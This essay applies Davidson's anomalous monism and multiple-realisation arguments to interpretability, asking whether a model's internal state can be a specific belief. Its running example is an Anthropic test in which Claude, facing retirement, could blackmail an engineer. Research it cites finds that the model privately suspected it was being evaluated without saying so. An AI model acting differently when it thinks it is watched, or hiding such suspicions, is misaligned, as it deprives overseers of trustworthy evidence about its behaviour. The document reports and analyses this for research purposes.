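# Can a particular internal state of an AI model be identified with a specific belief without general laws linking the two?

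## What it means to say that an internal state is a belief

Interpretability research explains what an AI model does by examining the computation inside it. Researchers work with numbers, but they often report their results in the words people use about one another, saying that the model believed this or intended that. Philosophers have long argued over whether such words can refer to particular brain states, and whether they could still do so if no general laws linked kinds of belief to kinds of brain state. The same dispute now applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One practical difference is that a developer can read and alter every number inside its own model.

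Anthropic tests its Claude models in a staged scenario where the model learns that an engineer is about to retire it and is having an affair. The test is whether the model resorts to blackmail. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned suspecting a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied a tool that turns the model's internal numbers into English, and the output included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." They describe such runs as cases where Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated."

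If the tool was right, then it seems that some internal state of the model, at some moment in that run, was Claude's belief that someone was testing it. Most of the difficulty is in explaining what it means for an internal state to be a belief.

### Weights, activations and directions

A language model takes in text as a series of pieces, each a word or part of a word, and computes how probable every possible next piece is. (Engineers call these pieces tokens, a usage unrelated to the philosophical one.) The computation involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Training sets them, and they then stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer, for each piece of text, while it processes a particular input. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*,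 contrast the temporary states of a single computation with the more permanent weights, which encode what the model has learned.

The n activations of one layer at one position specify a point in an n-dimensional space. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use this picture to explain what interpretability researchers mean by a direction. A model might learn to use one line through the space for furriness, so that its activations lie far along the line for a text about cats but not for a text about bridges. If h is the activation vector and v is a vector of length one pointing along the line, the distance along it is the dot product h · v. Single neurons would be poor candidates for this role because models appear to use more directions than they have neurons, so one neuron may contribute to dozens or hundreds of directions. Much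 of this is still a working hypothesis, though it has a fair amount of experimental support.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations alone. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used probes to compare what a model asserts while playing a historical figure with what it represents as true. They fed 800 true and 800 false statements to a model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in the main experiments, recorded the activation at a chosen layer on each statement's last token, and fitted a direction that separates the true statements from the false ones. The position of a new statement's activation along this direction gives its score, where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Their test statements include claims that Darwin's contemporaries accepted, such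 as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They report that instructing the model to play the part changed what it said but changed its internal representation of truth only slightly.

Unlike a probe, an intervention tests whether a model uses information or merely contains it. Researchers change an activation or a weight and observe what else changes. For example, Anthropic researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English text, other languages and photographs. When they amplified it, the model talked about the bridge even when asked about unrelated things, such as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

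### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

A belief needs a whole proposition, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. The bridge direction is not a belief, because "the Golden Gate Bridge" only names a thing, which is neither true nor false and so can't be believed. Philosophers use the term "propositional attitude" for any state directed at a proposition, including believing it, wanting it to be true, and intending to make it true.

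Some experiments do decode propositions from a model's internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Using probes on its activations, researchers could classify each of the sixty-four squares as black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. Each classification corresponds to a proposition that can be true or false, such as that a certain square is black.

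Knowing which proposition an internal state represents does not settle whether the model believes it. A model reading a story has to keep track of what each character thinks, and *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) examines how a model does this. The model then represents a proposition as something a character believes, but need not believe it itself. People likewise entertain propositions they doubt, and suppose things for the sake of argument. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) add the case of acceptance, where someone treats a proposition as good enough to act on without believing it. They doubt that present probes can distinguish acceptance from belief. An activation from which one can read "this is a test" might be a belief, a passing suspicion, or a record that the text resembles text found in tests. Fraser-Taliente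 and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they built an automatic grader for their tool's explanations. The hard part was separating those that refer to a test from those that only describe the format of the task.

The philosopher David Chalmers calls the project of explaining AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes "propositional interpretability". As a goal for the project, he proposes thought logging, in which a system would record a model's attitudes over time, each with its content and, where it makes sense, its strength. A chess-playing system's log might contain the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. One remedy is to log only the attitudes active at the time.

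That remedy relies on a distinction between occurrent and standing attitudes. A sleeping geographer still has the standing belief that Paris is in France, which gives rise to an occurrent judgment when somebody brings the matter up. Chalmers associates occurrent attitudes with a network's activations and standing ones with its weights. The claim about the blackmail run concerns an occurrent belief. Claims that a model "knows" where the Eiffel Tower is usually concern a standing belief, which need not correspond to any activation until a prompt elicits it.

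None of this assumes that language models have minds in the full sense. Chalmers allows a thinner notion of attitude that requires no mind, and Sturgeon and colleagues say they use "belief" as operational shorthand. The problem of matching attitudes to internal states arises equally for this thinner notion, because a belief in the thin sense must also be one state, several, or none.

### Types and tokens

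The word "noon" contains two letters if one counts kinds of letter and four if one counts marks on the page. A type is a repeatable kind, and a token is one dated instance of it. Claims about beliefs in networks come in both forms, and they can sound almost alike:

- This activation, in this run, realised the model's judgment that the statement about the aether is false.
- This direction is the model's belief that the statement about the aether is false.

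The claim about the activation is a token claim because it concerns one event. It would remain true if nothing like that event ever happened again. The claim about the direction is a type claim, even though it mentions only one model, because activations from any number of runs can lie along the same direction. Anyone who equates the direction with a belief that p is therefore committed to the generalisation that, in every run of this model over some range of inputs, the model believes p when h · v passes a certain threshold. A single run in that range where h · v passes the threshold but the model does not believe p would refute the generalisation, but not the token claim about another run.

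A truth direction sorts statements into those the model apparently represents as true and those it does not, but the content of the supposed judgment comes from the sentence the experimenter typed in. The direction is therefore not the belief that p for any particular p. For example, a reading of "false" on one activation counts as a judgment about the aether only because the input was about the aether.

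Experiments determine how far a type claim extends. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) varied the layer, the instructions and the difficulty of the task, and found that the choice of layer and an instruction to assess correctness both significantly influence the direction. Retraining can also change it. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a version of Llama that gives harmful answers across many topics, fitted a new truth probe to it, and compared the new direction with the old. The angle between them was roughly 55 degrees (a cosine of about 0.58). The two directions were clearly different, but the old one was still of some use, since the old probe detected the shift they were measuring.

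In such cases, researchers have a local regularity, a dependable correspondence within one model, or one version of it, and one range of inputs. A strict law would hold without exception and without an "other things being equal" clause. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that every mental event is a physical event, although no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. If both can be true, a claim that one particular state of a model is a certain belief (a token claim) could be true even if every corresponding claim about kinds of states and beliefs (a type claim) has exceptions.

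### Identity, realisation and correlation

The claim "this activation is the belief" has stronger and weaker readings. The strongest is identity, on which the activation and the belief are a single event with two descriptions. Whatever is true of the activation is then also true of the belief, including when it occurred and what it caused.

To say that an activation realises a belief is a weaker claim. It means that the activation performs, on that occasion, the function that makes something a belief, and that a different state could perform the same function in another model or in the next run. Friedman and Duede describe much current research in roughly these terms: researchers take a candidate state, list the functions characteristic of belief, and conclude that the state is a belief if it performs them. Philosophers also disagree about whether a belief is identical with the state that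 realises it or is something over and above that state.

Correlation is weaker still, since it requires only that the state tends to be present when the belief is. The state may be a by-product of the belief, or it may track something that usually accompanies the belief. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that their probes may respond to how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear, rather than to whether the model believes it.

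Identity and realisation can also hold in a single case, whereas correlation requires more than one. Evidence from a probe is about types, and researchers gather it over hundreds of inputs before applying it to one run.

The tool that translated Claude's activations is in the same position. It uses two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into text, the other reconstructs the activation from that text, and training adjusts both to bring the reconstruction closer to the original. Training never compares the text with what the model believes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the model's true belief is unobservable. They could, however, check whether the tool's mentions of testing became more or less frequent when they should. The mentions were more common on test transcripts than in ordinary use, and they increased when the researchers pushed the activations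 towards "this is a test". They tended to decrease when the researchers rewrote the prompts to look more realistic, although several of those differences were within the noise. This is decent evidence that the tool tracks something like suspicion of a test across many runs. It supports the claim about the one blackmail run only indirectly, on the assumption that this run resembles the others.

### Three separate questions

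Anyone who says that a particular internal state is a model's belief is taking a position on three matters:

1. whether the belief is an internal state at all;
2. which state it is;
3. how general a regularity has to hold before anyone can find that out.

Whether a model has beliefs, whether each belief is an internal state, and which state it is are separate questions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) infers beliefs from what models output and finds that highly capable models "are usefully described as holding beliefs". A reader can accept that result and deny that any single state inside the network is the belief. Another reader may be convinced that each belief is some state but have no means of telling which. Whether general laws are needed is a question about how we identify a belief, which is separate from what the belief consists in. Similarly, a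 doctor relies on general knowledge about infections to trace a fever to one infection, but that particular infection caused the fever.

Safety researchers need different answers for different purposes. If Claude thought the blackmail scenario was fictional, its good behaviour there is weak evidence about what it would do if it thought the situation was real. That worry depends only on whether Claude had the belief, not on where the belief is located or whether it has a location at all. Researchers who want to suppress the belief and rerun the test also need to know which state to alter. A company that wants an alarm to work in deployment needs a regularity that holds for untested inputs and survives the next round of training. Blame also depends on attributing beliefs, because people often define harmful behaviour relative to intent, as Smolin and Wilder observe. For example, a false statement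 is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false.

It is easy to read too much into the published figures for the same reason. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs that the model suspected a test in 16% of runs on a test of destructive actions while coding, on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary use. The researchers sampled 50 positions in each transcript and counted the transcript if the tool's text at any of them mentioned a test, so the 26% figure doesn't measure the model's confidence that it faced a test or count located beliefs. In the blackmail scenario, suspicion appeared in the tool's text less often than in the model's own writing, apparently because the 50 positions seldom included the passage where the model wrote it down. Anthropic advises reading the output for themes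 and looking for independent corroboration before fully trusting a finding.

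## Davidson's argument for identity without laws

Philosophers who identified mental events with brain events mostly expected the evidence to come from correlations. If pain always occurred with one kind of brain activity, that would be a reason to think that pain is that activity, and without the correlation there would be no reason to think so. In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson argued instead that individual mental events must be physical events because no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. He called this position anomalous monism. It is monism because it holds that every event is physical, and it is anomalous because it holds that mental events, described as mental, fall under no strict law.

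The argument has three premises:

1. Interaction: at least some mental events cause physical events or have physical events as causes.
2. Cause and law: wherever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two.
3. Anomalism: there are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

Davidson illustrates the interaction between mental and physical events with the sinking of the *Bismarck*, whose causes included perceptions, calculations and decisions. Physical events also cause mental ones, as when an approaching ship causes a lookout to believe that a ship is approaching.

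The premises look inconsistent. If the ship caused the belief, and a strict law covers every cause and its effect, then there should be a strict law linking ships to beliefs, which anomalism rules out.

Davidson's solution depends on distinguishing an event from its descriptions. An event, in his sense, happens once, at a particular time, and can be described in many ways. "The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79" and "the cause of the destruction of Pompeii" describe the same event. If one event causes another, it does so however the two are described. But laws relate kinds of event, so an event falls under a law only when it is described in the law's terms. Steven Yalowitz, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, gives the example of a bomb that brings down a bridge. If the explosion was the most newsworthy event of the day, then the most newsworthy event of the day caused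 the collapse, but nobody would look for a law linking newsworthiness to bridge collapses.

Davidson counts an event as mental if it has a mental description, one that uses a verb such as "believes" or "intends", and as physical if it has a purely physical description. The same event can have both.

### The derivation

Let m be a mental event that caused a physical event p.

1. By the cause-law premise, some strict law covers m and p under some description of each.
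2. By anomalism, that law does not describe m in mental terms.
3. So the law describes m in physical terms.
4. An event with a physical description is a physical event, so m is a physical event.

The same reasoning works when p causes m. The argument covers only mental events that have physical causes or effects. Davidson thought all mental events do, but he did not try to prove it.

Step 3 needs another premise, because a description could be neither mental nor physical. Davidson answers that strict laws require a closed system, one where nothing from outside can interfere, and that only physics seems likely to describe one. Psychology does not describe a closed system, since an injury can interrupt any train of thought. Yalowitz finds no conclusive argument in Davidson for excluding other sciences, such as chemistry and biology.

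The derivation does not require examining the brain. The philosopher Charles Taylor had written that we have no ground for identifying a particular mental event with a particular brain process unless one invariably accompanies the other. Davidson replied that a single dated event happens only once, so nothing can invariably accompany it. Taylor must therefore have meant kinds of event.

Identity without laws depends on Davidson's conception of events as particulars that can each be described in many ways. Davidson's critic Jaegwon Kim held instead that an event is an object's having a property. On Kim's account, someone's being in pain is the same event as their being in brain state B only if being in pain and being in state B are the same property, in which case the two must always occur together.

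### Why Davidson denies psychophysical laws

Davidson starts from failed attempts to define beliefs in terms of behaviour. For example, believing there is life on Mars might be defined as answering "yes" when asked whether there is. This works only if the person understands English and means to answer. Other conditions are needed too, such as noticing the question, and each added condition mentions another mental state. Davidson argues that such definitions fail because a belief affects behaviour only in combination with other beliefs, desires and other mental states, without limit.

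He then compares belief with length. Nobody can assign lengths to things unless "longer than" is transitive:

L(x, y) and L(y, z) → L(x, z)

If rod A seemed longer than rod B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, one could doubt the test or doubt that the rods were rigid. One could also give up transitivity, but then the concept of length would no longer apply to anything. Transitivity is partly constitutive of length, meaning it helps make length what it is.

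Principles of rationality are constitutive of belief in a similar way. To find out what people believe, an interpreter has to assume that they are mostly consistent and right, and that they tend to do what makes sense given what they want. Suppose someone says it is about to rain and then leaves without an umbrella. Perhaps she doesn't believe it, or she likes getting wet, or she was joking. The interpreter chooses the reading that makes the best sense of everything else she says and does, and may change it given more evidence.

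Physics has no such standard, since whether a neuron fires does not depend on whether its firing would make the person more reasonable. A strict law linking the neuron to the belief would require the physical and mental descriptions to match without exception, even though each is based on its own evidence. Davidson thinks we could never have good reason to expect that.

Davidson compares a law linking mental and physical events with the statement that all emeralds are grue. Something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain time t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald observed before t is grue, but this is no reason to expect the remaining emeralds to be blue, because the terms "emerald" and "grue" are not suited to being joined in a law.

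Davidson's comparison with grue has a limit. If a certain sort of mental event has usually accompanied a certain sort of physical event, that is often a good reason to expect it to do so again, whereas the emeralds observed before t are no evidence at all that the others are grue. He denies only that anyone could turn such a rule of thumb into an exceptionless law by adding more conditions in the same vocabulary. He calls these generalisations heteronomic, meaning that they can be evidence of a precise law, but one that could be stated only in a different vocabulary. He thinks most practical knowledge is of this kind. The regularity that a probe finds in a model's activations is also of this kind.

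How good is the argument? Davidson himself wrote that nothing he could say for the irreducibility of the mental deserved to be called a proof, and others have had trouble supplying one. The interdependence of beliefs can't be enough, because physical measurement is interdependent too, as Davidson later acknowledged. (He also drew on the claim that the evidence can leave several interpretations of a person equally good, but he thought that anomalism would hold without it.)

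Kim reconstructed the argument by supposing that strict laws tied the belief that p, together with the belief that p implies q, to physical state P1, and tied the belief that q to physical state P2. If a law of physics led from P1 to P2, physics would explain why people who have the first two beliefs also have the third. But the laws of physics could have been different, whereas the connection between those beliefs is supposed to be part of what believing is. Kim concluded that the linking laws can't exist. Yalowitz objects that Kim's argument relies on a strict law connecting beliefs with one another, which anomalism also rules out. William Child appealed instead to the endless detail that a psychological generalisation would have to include, but a generalisation about when a struck match lights would have to include endless detail too.

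Anomalism is therefore a well-motivated conjecture, but its truth matters little for identifying beliefs. Although Davidson's derivation would fail if strict psychophysical laws existed, researchers could then identify mental events by the older method of finding those laws.

### Whether causation needs strict laws

The argument depends more on the cause-law premise. Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that we can be sure that striking this match caused this flame, even though we know that many struck matches fail to light. Davidson can answer that the law may be about the molecules involved rather than about matches and striking, and that we can know one event caused the other without knowing the law.

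Nobody seems able to state a single strict law. Quantum physics also gives only probabilities for some events, but this is not a serious problem, because Davidson allows a strict law to be probabilistic as long as it includes everything that could affect the outcome.

*Mental Events* assumes, without argument, that every causal relation is covered by a strict law. Davidson later argued that we need laws to distinguish real changes from changes that exist only in how we talk. For example, chemists once described burning as the release of phlogiston, but we now deny that any such change took place, because there are no laws about phlogiston. As Yalowitz observes, this shows at most that causes need laws of some kind, and a law with an "other things being equal" clause would be enough.

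If such laws are enough, the derivation fails at its first step. It may be true that, other things being equal, people who want to greet a friend wave. That generalisation would then be enough to support the causal relation between a desire and a wave, so we could no longer infer that the desire has a physical description. Token identity might still be true, but it would need a different argument.

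### Whether supervenience brings the laws back

Davidson also claimed that the mental supervenes on the physical, meaning that two events can't be alike in every physical respect but differ in some mental respect. The derivation does not use this claim, but without a claim of this sort, anomalous monism would be compatible with mental descriptions attaching to physical events at random.

Supervenience seems to imply the laws that Davidson denies. Let P be the complete physical description of some event that is a belief that it is raining. Given supervenience, any other event that fits P must also be a belief that it is raining. So "All P events are beliefs that it is raining" looks like a strict law linking the physical to the mental.

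McLaughlin (2015), in *A Dilemma for Anomalous Monism*, examines the form of this objection that philosophers often attribute to Kim. Weak supervenience applies only to the actual world, so it allows that the same physical events could have accompanied different beliefs, or none, if the laws of nature had been different. It therefore doesn't explain how the mental depends on the physical. Strong supervenience does, because it holds across all possibilities, but it contradicts anomalism. McLaughlin thinks this is a false dilemma, although he finds a related problem that nobody has solved.

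Davidson chose weak supervenience. In "Thinking Causes" (in Heil and Mele's *Mental Causation*, 1993), he argued that weak supervenience requires every mental difference to come with some physical difference, but not the same one each time. Yalowitz replies that this merely replaces one strict law with many. Davidson also suggested that the mental's dependence on the physical might hold only other things being equal. Yalowitz considers this answer more promising, though philosophers have hardly explored it.

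If Kim is right, such laws exist, and anomalism in its strictest form may be false. But because P is a complete description, each law would cover only exact physical duplicates, and to establish it someone would already have to know that the first P event was a belief that it was raining. Nobody could use a law of this kind to discover what a person or a model believes.

### Whether mental properties do any causal work

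Suppose the derivation succeeds, and a woman's desire to greet a friend is a physical event that caused her hand to move. The event falls under a strict law because of its physical properties. Ted Honderich asked in 1982 whether its being a desire makes any difference to what it causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* retells his example of pears on a grocer's scale. The pears are green and French, but the scale reads one pound because of their weight. Honderich held that only properties that figure in strict laws are relevant to what an event causes. If so, anomalous monism implies that the fact that the event is a desire is as irrelevant to the hand's movement as the pears' colour is to the reading. Kim reached a similar conclusion by reasoning that if a cause's physical properties are sufficient for its effect, its mental properties play no part in causing it.

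Davidson's main reply in "Thinking Causes" was that the question makes no sense. Causation relates two events, and there is "no room for a concept of 'cause as'" that would add a third item, such as a property or a law. He compared it with weight: one thing weighs less than another, and it would be odd to add that it does so as a member of some class. Many philosophers have found this hard to accept. It makes sense to say that the pears moved the needle because they were heavy and not because they were green, which is a difficulty for Davidson.

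A better reply is that which properties matter depends on which effect one wants to explain. Yalowitz, in the *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, points out that the pears' colour is irrelevant to the reading on the scale but might well explain why a customer stopped to look. Similarly, activity in the brain and muscles may explain why the woman's hand went up, but her wanting to greet a friend explains why she waved. Davidson also pointed out that anomalous monism permits "other things being equal" laws about desires and actions. If laws make a property relevant to an effect, these laws give mental properties some relevance.

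Davidson also argued from supervenience that mental properties matter because a mental difference always comes with a physical difference. This seems to get the dependence backwards, since the physical difference is supposed to account for the mental one. The reply about explanation is also incomplete, because a decision to drink can explain why a glass moved as well as why someone performed the action of moving it.

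In interpretability, the same worry would be that Claude refrained from blackmail because certain numbers were large, and that it makes no difference whether those numbers amounted to a suspicion of being tested. On the explanatory reading, the suspicion is relevant if the model reliably behaves differently in similar runs when it suspects a test. Researchers can check this by comparing runs, without needing a strict law.

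### The argument applied to a neural network

Let m be the event of Claude judging that the scenario was a test in the blackmail run, and let p be the event of Claude producing its harmless reply.

Interaction is the most controversial premise when the argument is applied to a language model, because it presupposes that the model made a judgment at all. For people it is the easiest premise to accept, since Davidson could take it for granted that they believe and decide. Someone who doubts that Claude believes anything will not accept this premise, and the rest of the argument gives them no reason to.

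People who ascribe attitudes to the model, even in the thin sense that requires no mind, have good reason to treat those attitudes as causes. In a 1963 paper, Davidson observed that a man may have several reasons for moving his hand, such as swatting a fly, relieving a cramp and greeting someone, and yet act on only one of them. The reason he acted on is the one that caused the movement. Claude's harmless reply makes sense if the model suspected a test, and equally if it would not blackmail anybody. To say that it behaved well because it suspected a test is partly to say which of these caused the reply.

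The cause-law premise fares much better with a network than with a brain. Nobody can write down the laws that cover a human decision, but a developer has a complete specification of what its model computes. If hₗ stands for all the activations at layer l, the activations at the next layer are

hₗ₊₁ = fₗ(hₗ)

where the weights fix the function fₗ. The software usually draws the next piece of text at random from the model's probabilities, but this does no harm, since strict laws may be probabilistic.

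These equations still aren't strict laws in Davidson's sense. They hold only while the computer works properly, and a power cut or a faulty memory chip can make them false of a particular run. Computation, like psychology, is an open system, so a law without exceptions would have to be about the physics of the hardware.

For a network, however, we can reach a similar conclusion without relying on strict laws. The prompt influences the reply only through the activations. If Claude's judgment was an effect of the prompt and a cause of the reply, then it was either something in the computation or an extra cause of a reply that the computation already accounted for. Few people would accept the extra cause. This argument leaves open whether the judgment was identical with part of the computation or only realised by it. It also assumes that the judgment was a cause, so it will not persuade anyone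 who rejects interaction.

In replies to critics published in 1999, Davidson said that the strict law covering a mental event would describe a much larger region of space than the person or the action. Strict laws include every factor that contributes to an effect, whereas people giving explanations select the factors that interest them. The network's exact equations are like this on a small scale. The function fₗ takes in all the activations at a layer, and nothing in it marks one position or direction as the suspicion. Researchers make that selection, and they need other evidence for it.

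Davidson's reasons for anomalism concern how people ascribe attitudes, and none are specific to brains. Suppose researchers read "this is a test" from one of a model's activations and credit the model with that belief. They then find that it worked hard during the rest of the run to protect the engineer from harm, as if he were real. They might now say that the model had only considered the idea of a test without believing it. They would be revising their interpretation because the supposed belief fits poorly with everything else the model did, even though the activation is the same. They would still have to make such judgments if they knew every number in the model. Davidson similarly said of people that someone who knew the entire physical history of the world would not necessarily be able to predict or explain a single mental event described as such.

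A digital model with fixed weights, a fixed vocabulary and a limit on input length can process only finitely many inputs. If what the model believes depends only on its weights and activations (Tyler Burge's work on content gives reasons to doubt this), somebody could in principle list every activation pattern that goes with believing p. It would then be true without exception that the model believes p when and only when its activations are on the list. Davidson considered a similar possibility for people and replied that such a statement could be true without being a law, and his reply applies to the model too. The list would cover inputs that nobody has tried, but checking some entries would be no guide to the rest unless the entries had something in common. Whoever compiled the list would also have to interpret the model to decide which patterns belonged on it.

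Researchers can also get an exceptionless law by defining "the model believes p" to mean only that a certain probe's reading exceeds a threshold. Davidson would say that this changes the subject, because "belief" would no longer have anything to do with the model's reasons, goals and other beliefs. The technical term is harmless as long as nobody uses it to predict the model's behavior from how believers generally behave.

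Language models may also be less consistent than people, giving conflicting answers to the same question when its wording changes. For Davidson, an interpreter who finds no coherent pattern has no beliefs to ascribe, so such inconsistency would count against the interaction premise rather than make psychophysical laws more likely. Overall, the case for anomalism seems about as strong for a network as for a person.

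### Standing beliefs, and which event it is

Davidson says his theory does not cover states, insofar as they differ from events. A standing belief is a state rather than an event, so his argument for identity does not apply to it. He does count a change of belief as an event. A training step that gives a model a new standing belief could therefore be a mental event in his sense, and so could the judgment the model makes when a prompt raises the topic, but the belief that persists in the weights between the two could not. Someone might argue that the weights realise the belief because they dispose the model to make the right judgments. That argument is different from Davidson's, and it supports a claim about all the weights at least as well as a claim about any small part of them.

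The more serious limitation is that, even for the events the derivation covers, its conclusion is only that m is some physical event. Davidson acknowledged that one can know this "without knowing which one". In the blackmail run, m might be the activation at one layer for one piece of text, the activations at every layer for that piece, or everything the model computed over a whole paragraph. Each of these has a physical description, so the argument gives no reason to prefer any of them.

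Davidson's two accounts of when events are identical do not settle the matter either. In 1969 he held that events are identical if they have all the same causes and effects. To use that test, researchers would first have to distinguish the judgment's effects from those of everything else going on in the network. By 1985 he thought instead that events are identical if they occupy the same region of space and time. This account fits neural networks poorly, because a single activation can vary along many directions at once. If one activation contained both the judgment that the scenario was a test and the judgment that the engineer was married, the two would occupy the same memory at the same time. They would then count as one event, although a model could easily make either judgment without the other.

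Drew Leder argued in 1985 that the only possible evidence for a particular identity is a correlation between kinds. A single case can't show whether a brain event was the thought or merely happened alongside it, so we have to look at cases where one might occur without the other. Yalowitz answers that this confuses how we find out about an identity with what makes it true, and that Davidson allows all the correlations we might need, as long as we don't treat them as strict laws. This answer works as a defence of token identity, but it leaves open how many other runs researchers examining the blackmail run need, and how closely those runs must resemble this one.

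## How general a mapping has to be

To check whether Claude suspected a test in the blackmail run, researchers have to compare that run with others. They could use the same model on similar prompts or unrelated tasks, a retrained version of it, or another company's model. The best-known argument against matching mental states with physical states concerns a wider comparison, across every creature that could be in the mental state.

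### Multiple realisation

Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, asked what would have to be true if pain were a physical-chemical state of the brain. (The paper first appeared in 1967.) He took it for granted that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all feel pain. Their brains would then all have to be capable of the same state, and so would the brains of any extraterrestrials that feel pain, while no physically possible creature incapable of pain could ever be in it. Identity theorists made a similar claim about every psychological state, so one exception would be enough to refute them:

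1. If every psychological kind is a physical kind, then any two creatures in the same psychological state are in the same physical-chemical state.
2. There is some psychological state, such as hunger, that mammals and octopuses share although their physical-chemical states differ.
3. So not every psychological kind is a physical kind.

The second premise is an empirical claim. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely to be true, but he conceded that evolution sometimes produces the same structure twice. The eyes of octopuses and mammals are nearly identical, even though they evolved from different kinds of cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes that some defenders of reduction now dispute the premise. But if language models have beliefs, the premise is true of belief, because nothing in a computer chip is in the same physical-chemical state as a neuron.

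Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to economics and other sciences. On the view he was attacking, each law of a science such as psychology reduces to a law of physics. If S₁ → S₂ is the psychological law and P₁ → P₂ the physical one, then two "bridge laws" have to connect them:

S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂

Fodor's example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. People have paid for things with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. Each payment is a physical event, but a physical description that covered all of them would be a long list of unrelated items joined by "or":

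S ↔ P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ

Fodor accepted that a statement of this form could be true but denied that it would be a law, because joining two laws with "or" does not produce a third. For example, it is a law that sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. But it is not a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate production or heat.

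Token identity is compatible with all this, since every payment is still some physical event. Fodor also argued that we could have evidence for token identity without a uniform mapping. Suppose neuroscientists always find a brain event alongside a psychological event of a given kind, but the brain events are of different kinds. These pairings would support token identity as well as uniform ones would, provided the brain events share whatever makes a psychological event belong to its kind. If that is its behavioural effects, for instance, the brain events need only have the same behavioural effects, and neuroscience might be able to explain why they do. Fodor's argument thus replies to an objection Drew Leder made eleven years later, that only correlations between kinds could support a particular identity. Fodor's standard of evidence is still general, though, because it requires many events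 and some account of what makes a state a belief.

### Local reduction

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes two ways for an identity theorist to respond. One is to broaden the physical kind, so that pain is the state of being in P₁ or P₂ or any of the others. The other is to divide the mental kind, so that human pain and octopus pain are separate kinds, each with its own physical state.

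Putnam dismissed the first response as ad hoc. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, took it seriously and used it to argue for the second. His example was jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose that every piece of jade a geologist has tested melts at a certain temperature, and that all of them happened to be jadeite. The tests are then no reason to expect nephrite to melt at that temperature. If the physical states that realise pain in people and octopuses have as little in common as the two minerals, Kim argued, then findings about human pain are no guide to octopus pain either. He concluded that multiple realisation would leave psychological kinds "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". What remains is a set of local mappings:

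Humans are in pain if and only if they are in state N₁, and octopuses are in pain if and only if they are in state N₂.

Physics has a precedent for an identity that holds for only one kind of system. The temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, but a vacuum has no molecules, and its temperature depends on the radiation passing through it. Few people conclude from this that the identity is false for gases.

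McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, rejects Kim's conclusion about scientific kinds. One reason to doubt it is that the states that realise pain all count as pain because of what they do, such as making an animal protect an injured limb. A generalisation that depends only on what they do can carry over from one species to another, but a generalisation about the realising state can't, which is why a drug that blocks pain in people may do nothing for an octopus. Kim's conclusion therefore seems right for generalisations about realising states but wrong for those about what the states do. Similarly, a finding about how language models behave when they think they are in a test might carry over to a new model, but we shouldn't expect the new model to represent that thought with the same direction.

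David Lewis had already defended local identities in a 1969 review of Putnam's paper. He thought a sensible identity theorist would expect pain to be one state in people and a different one in molluscs, and perhaps even to vary from person to person. This is no more contradictory than saying that the winning lottery number changes from week to week.

In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis proposed that pain, for a given population, is whatever state typically plays the role of pain in that population. A Martian with a hydraulic mind can be in pain because the filling of certain cavities with fluid plays that role in Martians. A madman can also be in pain, even if his pain has none of the usual causes or effects, as long as he is in the state that plays that role in other people.

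Suppose that a certain activation usually makes a model behave as if it were in a test, but has no effect in one run. Lewis could say that the model still suspected a test in that run, because of what such activations usually do. The claim about that run would then depend on a regularity across runs, although the regularity could be narrow and have exceptions. It would also depend on the choice of population. Lewis preferred a population that is a natural kind, such as a species, and in which the individual is not exceptional, but he accepted that these preferences can conflict. Models don't belong to species, so the population could be all the runs of one version of Claude, all versions of Claude, or every model with a similar design. An activation might count as a suspicion relative to one of these populations but not another.

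### A scale of generality

A mapping between internal states and beliefs can cover anything from one run to every possible believer. In the table, h · v again measures how far an activation h lies along a direction v.

| Range | Example of a claim | What may still be true if the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| One run | This activation realised the judgment that p. | Some other state in the run realised it. |
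| One model in one context | On prompts like this one, the model judges that p whenever h · v is high. | The claim about a particular run, which now needs other evidence. |
| One model across contexts | The same holds whatever the prompt. | Each context has its own mapping. |
| Retrained copies | The same direction works after further training, or in a copy trained from scratch. | Each version has its own mapping, which works across contexts. |
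| Different architectures | Models of different designs judge that p by means of corresponding states. | All copies of one design share a mapping. |
| All believers | Anything that judges that p, human or artificial, is in one kind of state. | People share one mapping and some family of models shares another. |

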